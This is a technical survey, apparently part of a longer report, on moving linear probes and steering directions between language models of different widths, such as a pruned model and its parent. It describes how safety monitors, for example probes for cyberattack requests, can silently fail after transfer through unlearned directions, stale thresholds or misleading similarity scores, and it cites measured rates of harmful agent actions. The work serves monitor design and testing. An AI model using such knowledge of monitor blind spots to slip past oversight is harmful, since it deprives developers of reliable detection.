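In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested the harder case of models from three companies. They fitted maps between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B in all six directions, using 12,800 texts from Wikipedia. They used the activation at each text's last token, which avoided the problem of different tokenizers.

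They trained one probe to distinguish true from false answers to TruthfulQA questions and another to distinguish positive from negative Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops. When trained and tested on the same model, these probes reached an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98. They then moved each probe to the other two models and measured what fraction of the target probe's margin above chance (an AUC of 0.5) the moved probe achieved. As a control, they moved the probes using the steering rule.

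| Source and target | Truth, correct rule | Truth, steering rule | Sentiment, correct rule | Sentiment, steering rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 81% | 62% | 89% | 84% |
| Llama to Gemma | 89% | 10% | 86% | −10% |
| Qwen to Llama | 83% | 74% | 91% | 86% |
| Qwen to Gemma | 88% | 10% | 91% | 17% |
| Gemma to Llama | 91% | 83% | 91% | 86% |
| Gemma to Qwen | 89% | 87% | 91% | 85% |

With the correct rule, every probe kept 81% to 91%. With the steering rule, the probes transferred to Gemma did little better than guessing, and one did slightly worse than guessing. Gemma's activations probably vary strongly in directions that have little to do with truth or sentiment, like the tenfold coordinate in the example above, and the forward map gives these directions too much weight.

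The percentages understate the loss. Llama's truth probe kept 81% on Qwen, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.87, compared with 0.96 for Qwen's own probe. It therefore ranked a false answer above a true one in about 13% of pairs, compared with 4% for Qwen's own probe. The transferred probes kept only 65% to 79% of the separation between the two groups' scores.

Still, these results are better than the quality of the maps would suggest. The maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance in activations on unseen Wikipedia sentences, but only 13% to 26% on the TruthfulQA answers. A map can predict most of an activation badly and still get the one direction a probe uses roughly right. The overall fit is also a poor guide to which probes will transfer. Llama's truth probe kept 81% of its lead on Qwen with a map that explained 14% of the variance, and Qwen's truth probe kept 88% of its lead on Gemma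 with a map that explained 13%.

A developer can make a more useful check without labels by running both models on new texts of the relevant kind and comparing the old probe's scores with the transferred probe's. This measures how well the two probes agree, but not how often both are wrong.

Transferred steering directions did worse than transferred probes in 11 of 12 cases, keeping 44% to 93% of the effect of the target model's own direction. The comparison is rough, because the probe percentages measure ranking and the steering percentages measure a change in behaviour. The twelve cases also come from only three models, so any peculiarity of Gemma would affect eight of them.

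### A map may miss what its texts rarely contain

If a property never varies in the fitting texts, the regression can't learn how the target represents it. Suppose one coordinate of the target's activation is zero for ordinary text and becomes large only when someone asks for help with a cyberattack. If the 12,800 texts contain no such request, that coordinate is always zero, and ridge regression gives it a weight of zero. The transferred probe then doesn't use the coordinate it needs to detect these requests, even if the map fits ordinary text perfectly. Including such requests at a rate of one text in 10,000 would help little, since the regression would have only one or two examples.

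Chen and colleagues found a pattern of this kind when they transferred steering directions for the language of a response. They learned the map from mostly English web text. The table shows how often Gemma 2 9B answered in the desired language, first with a direction computed in that model and then with one transferred from Gemma 2 2B.

| Language | Own direction | Moved direction |
|---|---|---|
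| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Danish | 65% | 14% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |

Languages that were more common in the web text generally transferred better. This experiment tested steering rather than probes, and the model's own directions were sometimes unreliable. For French, the model's own direction worked in 9% of responses and the transferred one in 69%. But the transferred autoencoder probes also performed poorly on human languages and code.

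The same problem affects the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation. Web text doesn't contain them, and Chen and colleagues left them out when fitting their maps. They suspect this is why directions for following instructions transferred poorly between chat models. A probe that reads the last token of a chat prompt could transfer poorly for the same reason, because that token is often one of these markers.

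The remedy is to add unlabelled text that is likely to contain the property, in the format the probe will read. For a cyberattack probe, this text could come from security forums and logs of real prompts. Nobody has to mark which texts are harmful, because the old probe scores each one.

### The threshold has to be set again

As with probes on fine-tuned models, the old threshold may not work even when the AUC is good. The formula above gives the probe a new constant, but that constant generally won't be right for the old threshold.

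However, regression pulls its predictions toward the average. Suppose the old probe gives ordinary texts an average score of −4, and the regression explains half of the variance in the scores. On average, it predicts only half of a text's distance from −4. A harmful prompt that the old probe scores at 2 is 6 above the average, so its predicted score is about −4 + 3 = −1. With a threshold of zero, the old probe flags the prompt and the new one doesn't, even if the new probe ranks every prompt correctly.

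Part of the recalibration needs no labels. If nearly all ordinary prompts are harmless, the developer can choose a threshold that flags the same share of them as before, which keeps false alarms at about the old level. But to find out how many harmful prompts the probe now misses, the developer needs some prompts known to be harmful.

### Does the map carry what is specific to the target?

A probe may be meant to detect something about the text, such as its language, or about the model, such as whether it is about to make a mistake. A map learned from shared text might work better for the first kind of probe, because it captures what the two models have in common.

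Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, found evidence for this concern. He trained one model to describe Qwen3-1.7B's activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from those descriptions. He then used ridge maps to apply both, unchanged, to larger Qwen3 models. For the 8B model, mapping an activation down to the 1.7B model's width and back preserved 58% of its variance. Adding the verbal description in between reduced this to 33%, compared with 63% for the 1.7B model's own activations when described and rebuilt.

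Vitenko also looked at points in a chain of reasoning where the small and large models differed in how likely they were to start doubting their work. If the descriptions captured the large model's own state, they should have differed in the same way, but the correlations were weak (0.07 to 0.19). The descriptions mostly reflected the text that both models had read.

Sadeghi and Becker found, however, that a probe for a model's own limits can transfer well. They trained a third set of probes to recognise questions that a model couldn't answer correctly in six attempts. The labels came from each model's own answers and matched only moderately between models. The moved probes still kept 89% to 96% of the target probe's lead over chance, more than the truth probes did. Some questions are probably hard for every model, which would help a moved probe, so the result doesn't prove that the map carries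 each model's particular gaps in knowledge.

A pruned model may no longer recall facts that its parent model can. A new probe trained by regression on the parent's scores learns to predict which inputs are difficult for the parent. To detect the facts lost in pruning, a developer would need labels from the pruned model itself.

Steering transferred better than reading in Vitenko's experiments. He moved a direction that discourages repeated checking from the 1.7B model to three larger ones, the largest with 235 billion parameters. On 400 mathematics questions, the direction shortened their output by 30% to 35%, while random directions mapped the same way lengthened it. He had to tune the strength separately for each model, just as a moved probe needs a new threshold. On competition problems, the direction lowered the larger models' accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points.

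### Why should an affine map exist at all?

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose that models with the same tokenizer and training data learn activations that an affine map can turn into one another. They imagine a large set of features that all such models share. For each text, a long vector u combines the active features, and every model keeps its own compressed version of it. Leaving out the constants, this gives

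h_A = P_Aᵀu  and  h_B = P_Bᵀu

where the matrices P_A and P_B determine what each model keeps. The map from A to B would first recover u from h_A and then compress it again with P_Bᵀ.

But u has more entries than either activation, so h_A usually can't determine all of it. The map from A to B is exact only if A keeps everything that B keeps. If someone has just sliced a model's residual stream and left its earlier layers otherwise unchanged, the parent's activation determines the pruned model's, but not the reverse. Moving a steering direction from the parent to the pruned model uses the exact map from parent to pruned activations, but moving a probe the same way requires the inexact map from pruned to parent activations.

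The paper's main evidence is that steering directions from Gemma 2 2B worked in Gemma 2 9B. The researchers posed multiple-choice questions about a range of behaviours and measured how strongly the 9B model preferred one answer over the other. On most tasks, the moved directions changed these preferences in much the same way as the 9B model's own directions did. (Bello and colleagues add the map's constant when they move a steering direction, although it should cancel.)

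A second piece of evidence is weak because it rests on a fit that is no better than chance. Bello and colleagues took the 16,384 feature vectors of a published autoencoder for each model and fitted a linear map from one set to the other. They call the total error of about 114 low because random matrices gave far larger errors. But the feature vectors in these autoencoders have length 1, and for random vectors of that length, a map from 3584 dimensions would leave about 78% of the squared length unexplained, which corresponds to an error of 113. The random matrices probably did worse only because their entries were larger. A chance-level fit is expected here because two separately trained autoencoders list their features in unrelated orders.

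### A test on a pruned model and its parent

Nearly all of these experiments used separately trained models. A pruned model should be an easier target because it starts from its parent's weights.

*PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026), a steering study, comes close to a direct test with one pair of models. It aimed to change how often models with access to software tools propose harmful actions, such as filtering out job applicants from poor neighbourhoods. The researchers computed a direction associated with such actions in a smaller model, mapped it to a larger one, and subtracted it from the larger model's activations. Because they fitted each map on only 1,024 harmless requests, they first reduced both models' activations to their 256 strongest principal components.

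| Source and target | Error of the map | Unsafe actions before | Unsafe actions after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B to 27B | 0.33 | 1.0% | Not tested |
| Ministral 3 8B to 14B | 0.25 | 18.6% | 10.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B to 70B | 0.60 | 48.4% | 13.0% |

The error is the squared prediction error on new harmless requests, scaled so that 0 is a perfect prediction. The Llama map had the largest error but also the largest effect, so a map's error predicts steering success as poorly as it predicts probe success. Random directions changed the rate by at most 1.6 points. However, the size of Llama's improvement is uncertain, because it ranged from 12 to 39 points depending on which language model judged the responses. In a test that pushed Llama the other way, toward unsafe actions, a direction built from shuffled labels had a larger effect than the real one. Some of the effect may therefore have little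 to do with the behaviour the direction is supposed to represent.

The Ministral pair is the most relevant because the 8B model is a narrower, pruned version of the 14B model. Bonás and colleagues mapped activations from the 8B model to the 14B model, and a developer would need this same map to move a probe from the parent to the pruned model. The map had the smallest error of the three, but the pairs differ in too many other ways to attribute this to shared ancestry. With an error of 0.25, a probe could still fail if it depends on a direction that the map predicts badly, and the researchers did not use the map to transfer any probes.

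## Can a classifier be defined so that it does not depend on the hidden dimension?

Developers can train the classifier on a description of the input that has the same length in every model, so they don't have to fit a learned map again for every new target model.

One way to describe an input with a list of numbers whose length doesn't depend on the hidden dimension is to choose a few hundred reference texts and measure how similar the input's activation is to each reference's activation. With 300 references, the description has 300 numbers, whether the hidden dimension is 4096 or 3072. Each similarity is between two activations from the same model, so nobody has to match the coordinates of different models.

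### Relative representations

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, call the reference inputs anchors and the list of similarities a relative representation. For m anchors a₁ to a_m, it is

r(x) = (cos(h(x), h(a₁)), …, cos(h(x), h(a_m)))

where h(x) is the activation for input x and cos is the cosine similarity, cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖). A developer trains and moves a classifier as follows:

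1. Choose the anchor texts, run them through the source model and store their activations.
2. Compute r(x) for each labelled training text and train a classifier on these lists.
3. Run the same anchors, in the same order, through the target model.
4. Compute r(x) from the target's activations and apply the classifier unchanged.

The target model needs no labels or training. Moschella and colleagues advise taking anchors from every class the classifier should recognise, so the anchors for a probe that detects cyberattack requests should include some of those requests.

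Here is an example with three anchors and two models, one of width 4 and one of width 2:

| | Activation, width 4 | Activation, width 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Anchor 2 | (1, −1, 1, −1) | (0, 1) |
| Anchor 3 | (2, 0, 2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| New input | (7, −1, 7, −1) | (3, 4) |

In the wide model, the input's dot product with anchor 1 is 12 and their lengths are 10 and 2, so the similarity is 12/20 = 0.6. In the narrow model, it is 3/5 = 0.6. The other two similarities are 0.8 and 0.99 in both models. A classifier with weights (−1, 1, 0) therefore gives the input a score of 0.2 in both models, which is above its threshold of zero.

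### What the similarities ignore

Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two vectors, so rotating all activations, reflecting them, or multiplying them by the same number doesn't change it. Shuffling the coordinates of all activations in the same way, which can hide a model's origin, doesn't change it either. Adding a constant vector to every activation does change the angles, but the developer can correct for this by first subtracting each model's average activation.

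Unequal scaling is harder to correct. If the narrow model's first coordinate becomes ten times as large, the input becomes (30, 4) and the anchors become (10, 0), (0, 1) and (10, 1). The similarities change from (0.6, 0.8, 0.99) to about (0.99, 0.13, 1.00), and the score falls from 0.2 to −0.86, which reverses the classification.

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that under standard conditions, if two models of equal width have the same outputs, an invertible affine map relates their final-layer activations. Such a map can stretch some directions more than others, so two models can differ in this way even if they behave identically.

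The choice of anchors limits the classifier too. If it is linear with weights v₁ to v_m, its score is

v₁cos(h, a₁) + … + v_m cos(h, a_m) + b = (v₁a₁/‖a₁‖ + … + v_m a_m/‖a_m‖)·h/‖h‖ + b

where a_j now stands for the anchor's activation. This is an ordinary linear probe on the activation after scaling it to length 1, and its weight vector is a weighted sum of the anchors. The classifier therefore ignores any direction at right angles to all the anchors. With 300 anchors and a width of 4096, there are at least 3,796 such directions.

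### The experiments of 2022

Moschella and colleagues trained a classifier to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews using an English language model, then applied it to separate models for other languages. They used either translated reviews or matching Wikipedia sentences as anchors. The table gives F1-scores.

| Language of the target model | Raw activations | Translated reviews as anchors | Wikipedia sentences as anchors |
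|---|---|---|---|
| English (the source itself) | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| French | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Japanese | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

The moved classifier was no better than guessing on raw activations. Anchors helped a lot, even when they came from a different kind of text, but the Japanese result was still poor.

They also moved classifiers between four image networks, some with different widths. On a task with 20 classes, the moved classifiers scored 0.53 to 0.85, compared with 0.80 to 0.92 for classifiers trained and tested on activations from the same network. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the scores were 0.31 to 0.62, compared with 0.73 to 0.82. So the method can move classifiers between networks of different widths, but it loses much of the detail needed for fine distinctions.

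### Correcting for unequal scaling

Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, replace the cosine with

s(h, a) = (h − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (a − μ)

where μ is the model's average activation and S is the covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary in each direction. Multiplying by S⁻¹ divides out this variation. In the stretched example, the product of the first entries for the input and anchor 1 grows from 3 × 1 to 30 × 10, but the variance of that coordinate also grows a hundredfold, and the division cancels the change. The same argument holds for any invertible affine map.

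They also use better anchors. Each one is a weighted average of many texts' activations, with the same weights in every model. They learned the weights without using the target model, then tested classifiers on it:

| Classifier trained on | Applied to | Target's own classifier | Random anchors, cosine | Learned anchors, new similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English BERT | French BERT | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
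| English BERT | Chinese BERT | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| RexNet | ViT-base | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| ViT-small | RexNet | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.79 |

The table shows F1-scores, for sentiment in reviews in the BERT rows and for the image task with 20 classes in the others. The moved classifiers scored within 0.03 of the target's own classifiers. Both changes were necessary, because the new similarity often did worse than the cosine when the anchors were random.

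For generative language models, Svendsen and colleagues tested only whether the descriptions matched. They ran template-generated sentences through GPT-2, GPT-2 medium, TinyLlama and Gemma 3 1B, whose widths range from 768 to 2048. For each sentence in one model, they searched for the nearest description in another. The nearest description belonged to the same sentence in 0.3% to 10% of cases with random anchors and cosines, and in 82% to 96% with their own method. This result is encouraging for probes but doesn't show that they would work, because detecting a property is a different task from matching sentences. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, which showed how refusal training harms ordinary probes, proposes using relative representations for safety monitors.

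None of these tests used a parent and its pruned copy. Since the copy starts from the parent's weights, plain cosines may work better there than they did between GPT-2 and Gemma. The new similarity may also work poorly on a pruned residual stream, because dividing by the variance gives weak directions as much influence as strong ones, and SliceGPT deletes the weak ones. If the deleted directions were 30% of the total but held only 1% of the energy, every similarity would lose 30% of its terms, while the plain cosines would hardly change.

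In practice, Svendsen and colleagues mix 15% of the average variance into S for numerical stability. A direction with a hundredth of the average variance then has about 6% of the influence of an average one. This should limit the harm from pruning, but it makes the correction for unequal scaling inexact.

### Rebuilding a probe from a few examples

Relative representations require a new classifier, trained on similarities from the start. Leask and Al Moubayed, in *Probing by Analogy*, instead start from an existing linear probe. They write its weight vector as a weighted sum of as few as ten activations, with no loss of performance on the task:

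w_A ≈ c₁h_A(x₁) + … + c₁₀h_A(x₁₀)

To rebuild the probe in another model, a developer runs the same ten texts through it and uses the same coefficients:

w_B = c₁h_B(x₁) + … + c₁₀h_B(x₁₀)

The new vector automatically has the target's width. If the model was changed only by slicing the residual stream, so that h_B = Vᵀh_A, the sum equals Vᵀw_A, up to the error of the original approximation. The algebra for known pruning gives the same weights, but here the developer doesn't need to know V.

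Leask and Al Moubayed describe their probes as invariant to affine transformations. Whether that helps a developer depends on what stays the same. Suppose h_B = Mh_A + t. The rebuilt vector is then

w_B = Mw_A + (c₁ + … + c₁₀)t

If the coefficients sum to zero, the constant t cancels and w_B is exactly the transformed direction Mw_A. The coefficients are therefore invariant, but the probe's scores generally change, because a plain weighted sum follows the steering rule from the previous section. That rule suits a probe only if the map is a rotation.

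In the three-anchor example, the coefficients (−1, 1, 0) give a rebuilt probe of (0, −2, 0, −2) in the wide model and (−1, 1) in the narrow one. The input scores 4 and 1 respectively, so both models give the same verdict. After the tenfold stretch, the rebuilt probe is (−10, 1) and the score is −296. The correct probe would be (−0.1, 1), which keeps the score at 1.

The covariance can fix this too. The developer finds coefficients for S_A w_A instead of w_A, using activations with the average subtracted, and multiplies the rebuilt sum by S_B⁻¹. Any invertible affine map then changes the scores by at most an added constant. If the sum includes all the available texts, and each text's coefficient is its old probe score minus the average score, all divided by the number of texts, the result is the previous section's regression on old scores without the ridge penalty. Using only ten texts would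 require far less storage, but estimating S_B would still take thousands of unlabelled texts.

So far the evidence for rebuilt probes comes from fine-tuning, which doesn't change a model's width. Leask and Al Moubayed found that simple transformations of parts of the activation space sometimes partly explained why probes transferred poorly from a base model to its fine-tuned version. A related method, *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025), represents each activation as a sparse sum of entries from a dictionary of stored example activations. Each entry corresponds to a token in a known prompt, so researchers can compare two models' dictionaries even when they can't compare the models' activations directly.

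Reference probes can replace reference texts. Lee and Kondor consider two models, each with a set of probes, where both sets produce the same possible scores on the same inputs. They prove that if one ignores the directions that no probe reads, the remaining activation spaces match exactly, whatever the models' widths. By aligning these shared spaces, they moved safety monitors from Qwen-7B to Mistral-7B without labels from the target model. However, a monitor that depends on a direction outside the shared space can't transfer.

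### A shared dictionary of features

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two or more models at once. Instead of choosing reference inputs, researchers let it learn a common list of features. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, give the first application to models with different architectures. In simplified notation, leaving out constants, the crosscoder computes

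z = TopK((E_A h_A + E_B h_B)/2), with h_A ≈ D_A z and h_B ≈ D_B z

TopK keeps only the strongest features (200 per token on average in the experiments) and sets the others to zero. The encoder E_A has one column for each entry of h_A, and E_B has one for each entry of h_B, so the two models can have different widths. The list z has the same length for both models, and a classifier could take it as input.

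To test whether both models use a feature, researchers usually compare the Euclidean lengths of the feature's columns in D_A and D_B. The wider model's column has more entries, so it tends to have a greater length even if its entries are no larger. If typical entries are the same size in both models, widths of 4096 and 1024 would give the wider model two thirds of the combined length instead of half. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) corrects for this by dividing each length by the square root of the model's hidden dimension.

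Training takes a lot of data and computation. Jiralerspong and Bricken used 100 million pairs of activations, matched so that both tokens ended at the same point in the text, and a dictionary of 131,072 features. With that many features, the encoder for a model of width 4096 has about 537 million weights. Running that encoder in a monitor would add roughly 7% to the computation that an 8-billion-parameter model does for each token.

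A more basic obstacle is that z depends on both models' activations, while a deployed monitor should need only the target's. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a dictionary works when one model runs alone. It used four models with about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. The table gives the share of the activations' variance that each method reproduced.

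| | Average of four models | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate autoencoder for each model | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| SharedSAE | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Ordinary crosscoder | 0.57 | 0.23 |

SharedSAE does better because it selects the active features using a single random model in half of the training steps. In the other steps, it uses all four models together, after scaling that keeps the model with the largest activations from dominating.

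To add a new model, Ognev and colleagues freeze the dictionary and train only an encoder, a decoder and constants for that model. They run the original models on the same text to determine which features should be active. They tested this with four models, adding each in turn to a dictionary trained on the other three. On average, the explained variance for the added model was 98% of that achieved by an autoencoder trained separately for it. A developer could add a pruned model in the same way and keep using the old classifier on the features.

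The classifier might still receive somewhat different input. When each of the four models independently selected 128 features for the same token, all four had an average of 59 in common. A classifier that relies on one or two features could therefore fail if the target model doesn't select them. But some features are dependable. Ognev and colleagues searched for features that separated matched pairs of texts in all four models, and the six they examined most closely responded to much the same contexts in three models attached later.

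Joint training can also make two models look more alike than they are. Jiralerspong and Bricken note that the training objective favours shared features, and they reserve part of their dictionary for features found in only one model. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) concludes that the standard objective overestimates what two models share when their activations differ substantially.

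### Storage, work on the new model and lost information

| Method | What the developer keeps | What the developer computes on the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors with cosines | Anchor texts and a classifier with one weight per anchor | The anchors' activations |
| Learned anchors with the covariance | Several thousand texts, the weights that combine them and the classifier | Those texts' activations, their average and their covariance |
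| Rebuilt probe | About ten texts, their coefficients and the threshold | The texts' activations |
| Shared dictionary | The dictionary, the classifier and the original models | A new encoder and decoder, trained on matched text |

For a single pruned model, regression on the old probe's scores is probably the better choice while the source model is still available, because it adjusts the probe directly to the pruned model. Anchors make more sense for a developer who wants to publish one classifier for many models, since users would need only the anchor texts and the classifier's weights.

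No method in the table can recover information that pruning has removed. In the earlier example where the cut kept 99% of the energy, the activations (10, 1) and (10, −1) both became 10. The two inputs would therefore have the same similarities to any set of anchors, the same score on any rebuilt probe, and the same features from a newly trained encoder.

A crosscoder can hide this loss if the developer tests the classifier with both models running. The parent's activation still differs between the two inputs, so z does too, and the classifier may work perfectly in the test. It would fail in use, when only the pruned model supplies the activations, so the developer has to test it with the pruned model running alone.

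## How are representations of different dimensions compared, and what does a high similarity score show?

Before moving a classifier to a pruned model, a developer might want to know how closely that model's activations still resemble the parent's. Cosine similarity needs vectors with the same number of dimensions, so researchers run the same inputs through both models and compare how each model arranges them relative to one another. But the resulting score can be almost perfect even when the pruned model has lost the information the classifier needs.

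### Comparing tables instead of vectors

Suppose m texts go through both models. The parent's activations form a matrix X_A with m rows and d_A columns, and the pruned model's form X_B with m rows and d_B columns. Subtract the average from each column, then multiply each matrix by its own transpose:

K_A = X_A X_Aᵀ  and  K_B = X_B X_Bᵀ

Both products are m × m matrices, whatever the widths of the models. The entry in row i and column j is the dot product of the activations for texts i and j, which measures how similarly the model represents the two texts.

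Two tables of the same size are easy to compare. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) for this purpose:

CKA = (sum of K_A(i,j) × K_B(i,j) over all i and j) / (‖K_A‖ ‖K_B‖)

The double bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is therefore the cosine similarity of the two tables, each read as one long list of numbers. It ranges from 0 to 1.

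The same number also follows from the coordinates:

CKA = ‖X_BᵀX_A‖² / (‖X_AᵀX_A‖ ‖X_BᵀX_B‖)

X_BᵀX_A has one entry for each pair of coordinates, one from each model, and the entry is large if the two vary together. The second formula uses less memory when there are many texts. For 100,000 texts and widths of 4096 and 2560, the tables of texts would have 10 billion entries each, while the largest matrix in the second formula has about 17 million.

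Rotating a model's activations, reordering their coordinates or multiplying them all by one number leaves CKA unchanged. A developer can therefore compare Mistral's rotated models with their parents without knowing the rotation. Scaling coordinates separately does change CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues consider an advantage because they found that networks trained from different random starts have similar large principal components. A measure unaffected by such scaling could not distinguish two networks that agree only in their strongest directions from two that agree only in their weakest.

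### A score of 0.99995 without the label

This sensitivity to scale is a problem for a probe that depends on a weak direction. In the earlier example with the activations (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1), pruning keeps only the first coordinate and so loses the label, which is the sign of the second.

The columns already average zero. In the parent, the squares of the first coordinate add up to 400 and those of the second to 4, and the cross products cancel, so

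X_AᵀX_A has 400 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere
X_BᵀX_B = 400
X_BᵀX_A = (400, 0)

CKA = 400² / (√(400² + 4²) × 400) ≈ 0.99995

The score is so high because the two tables of dot products are nearly identical. The dot products of the first input with all four inputs are 101, 99, −99 and −101 in the parent, and 100, 100, −100 and −100 after pruning. The label changes the parent's values only slightly, as in the difference between 101 and 99, and pruning removes that difference.

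If pruning had kept the second coordinate instead, the probe would still work perfectly, but CKA would be 0.01. CKA can also be low when the model has lost no information. Multiplying the second coordinate by 100 preserves every distinction between the inputs, but the CKA between the original and stretched activations is 0.02.

For a cut along principal components, as in SliceGPT, the calculation generalises. If λ_j is the variance along component j, and nothing else in the model has changed, then

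CKA = √(sum of λ_j² over the kept components / sum of λ_j² over all components)

CKA squares the variances, so a component with a hundredth of the top component's variance has only a ten-thousandth of its influence. The formula for a probe's error does not square the variance, and a large probe weight along a component can make up for its small variance. CKA includes no such weight because it is computed without the probe.

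Low scores between models that do the same thing also occur after real training. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained linear autoencoders, small networks that compress their input with one matrix and rebuild it with another. The best solutions for a given dataset all rebuild the input identically and differ only by an invertible linear map of the hidden activations. Without regularisation, none of 48 pairs of runs reached a CKA of 0.99 at any finite training set size. With weight decay, which penalises large weights, pairs reliably reached 0.99 once each run had 4,096 examples.

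### Canonical correlations and the number of inputs

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) removes the effect of scale. It finds a weighted sum of the parent's coordinates and a weighted sum of the pruned model's coordinates that correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until there are as many pairs as the narrower model has coordinates. The similarity score is the average of these correlations, or of their squares.

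This score stays the same under any invertible linear map, including the hundredfold stretch. Raghu and colleagues, who introduced a variant of CCA for neural networks, argued that it should, because the next layer can undo such a map. A newly trained linear probe can largely undo it too.

Some similarity scores stay the same when an invertible linear map is applied to the activations. Kornblith and colleagues object that such a score becomes meaningless when the width reaches the number of inputs. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 texts through a model with a hidden dimension of 4096. Weighted sums of the 4096 columns of activations can then usually produce any list of 1,000 numbers, including random ones. When they can, the activations have full rank, and an invertible linear map can turn them into any other full-rank set of the same width. The score must then be the same for both sets, even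 if one came from a language model and the other from a random number generator. For the same reason, a probe with 4096 weights can fit any labels on the 1,000 texts without learning anything.

More inputs solve the problem only gradually. For unrelated representations, the average squared correlation is

d_max / (m − 1)

where d_max is the larger width, as long as it is below m − 1. This follows from the chance overlap of two random subspaces. With widths of 4096 and 2560 and 10,000 texts, unrelated activations would still score 0.41.

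CCA has another weakness when it compares a pruned model with its parent. If pruning only removes directions from the residual stream, each of the pruned model's coordinates is a weighted sum of the parent's, so every canonical correlation is 1 whether pruning removed one direction or 4,000.

Raghu and colleagues' singular vector CCA (SVCCA) first discards the lowest-variance principal components, usually keeping enough to explain 99% of the variance. This makes the result less sensitive to noise but can remove the direction a probe uses before the comparison. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps all the components but gives more weight to correlations that account for more of one model's activations.

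### Distances, neighbours and stitched networks

Orthogonal Procrustes distance measures how far apart two representations remain after the best possible rotation. Its square is

‖X_A‖² + ‖X_B‖² − 2‖X_AᵀX_B‖_*

where ‖·‖_* is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of such measures, note that this formula also works for unequal widths. It gives the same result as adding columns of zeros to the narrower matrix and then finding the best rotation. Adding zeros ruined the probe in the earlier example because its weights were fixed, but here the rotation can adjust to them. Researchers usually centre both matrices and scale them to length 1, so the squared distance runs from 0 to 2.

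For each input, nearest-neighbour overlap finds the k closest other inputs in each model and calculates the share that appears in both lists. It then averages this share over all inputs. The method uses only the order of the distances, so applying any increasing function to all the distances leaves the overlap unchanged.

Stitching feeds one network's activations through a map into another network's later layers and measures how well the combined network performs. Chen and colleagues used it to test their maps between language models. Researchers can fit the map by regression, as they do when transferring probes (direct matching), or train it to make the combined network give the right answers on labelled examples (task-trained stitching).

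| Measure | Changes that don't affect it | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Rotation, reordering, uniform scaling, constant shift | The same inputs in both models |
| CCA | Any invertible affine map | Many more inputs than the larger width |
| SVCCA | Rotation, reordering, uniform scaling, constant shift | The same inputs and a cut-off for weak components |
| Procrustes, after centring and scaling | Rotation, reordering, uniform scaling, constant shift | The same inputs |
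| Nearest-neighbour overlap | Any change that preserves the order of distances from each input | The same inputs and a choice of k |
| Stitching by direct matching | Invertible affine maps of the first network's activations | Unlabelled inputs, enough to fit the map |
| Task-trained stitching | Usually the same maps | Labelled inputs and the receiving network's later layers |

All of these measures can compare representations of different widths. The next table shows their scores on the four inputs, comparing the parent with each of the two possible cuts. The last row shows the results of applying the parent's probe after mapping each pruned representation back to the parent's space by direct matching.

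| Measure | Keeps the first coordinate, loses the label | Keeps the second coordinate, keeps the label |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.99995 | 0.01 |
| CCA | 1 | 1 |
| SVCCA, keeping 99% of the variance | 1 | 0 |
| Squared Procrustes distance (0 is best) | 0.01 | 1.80 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, k = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Variance explained by direct matching | 99% | 1% |
| Accuracy of the parent's probe after direct matching | 50% | 100% |

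CCA can't distinguish the cuts, and every other measure of the whole representation ranks the cut that destroys the label first. Only the row that includes the probe ranks the cuts correctly.

### Testing the measures against probes

The four inputs are an extreme case, but Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, found the same problem in BERT, a language model with a hidden dimension of 768. They deleted the principal components of its last layer one by one, starting with the weakest, and trained a new probe at each step to tell positive from negative film reviews. Each deletion leaves the activations with fewer entries, so the procedure closely resembles slicing the residual stream at a single layer.

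Their threshold for detecting a change was the distance between two BERT models trained from different random starts, since they reasoned that such models are essentially alike. The table shows how much they had to delete before each measure exceeded that distance. The probe's accuracy was 80% before any deletion, and chance is 50%.

| Measure | Components deleted | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
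| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA didn't detect the removal of components until only about 23 of the 768 remained, by which point the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over chance.

The threshold is easy for a pruned model to meet, though, because a pruned copy should resemble its parent much more closely than an independently trained network does. A developer could set a stricter threshold to notice the damage earlier, but this doesn't help if the probe uses a direction with almost no variance, as with the four inputs.

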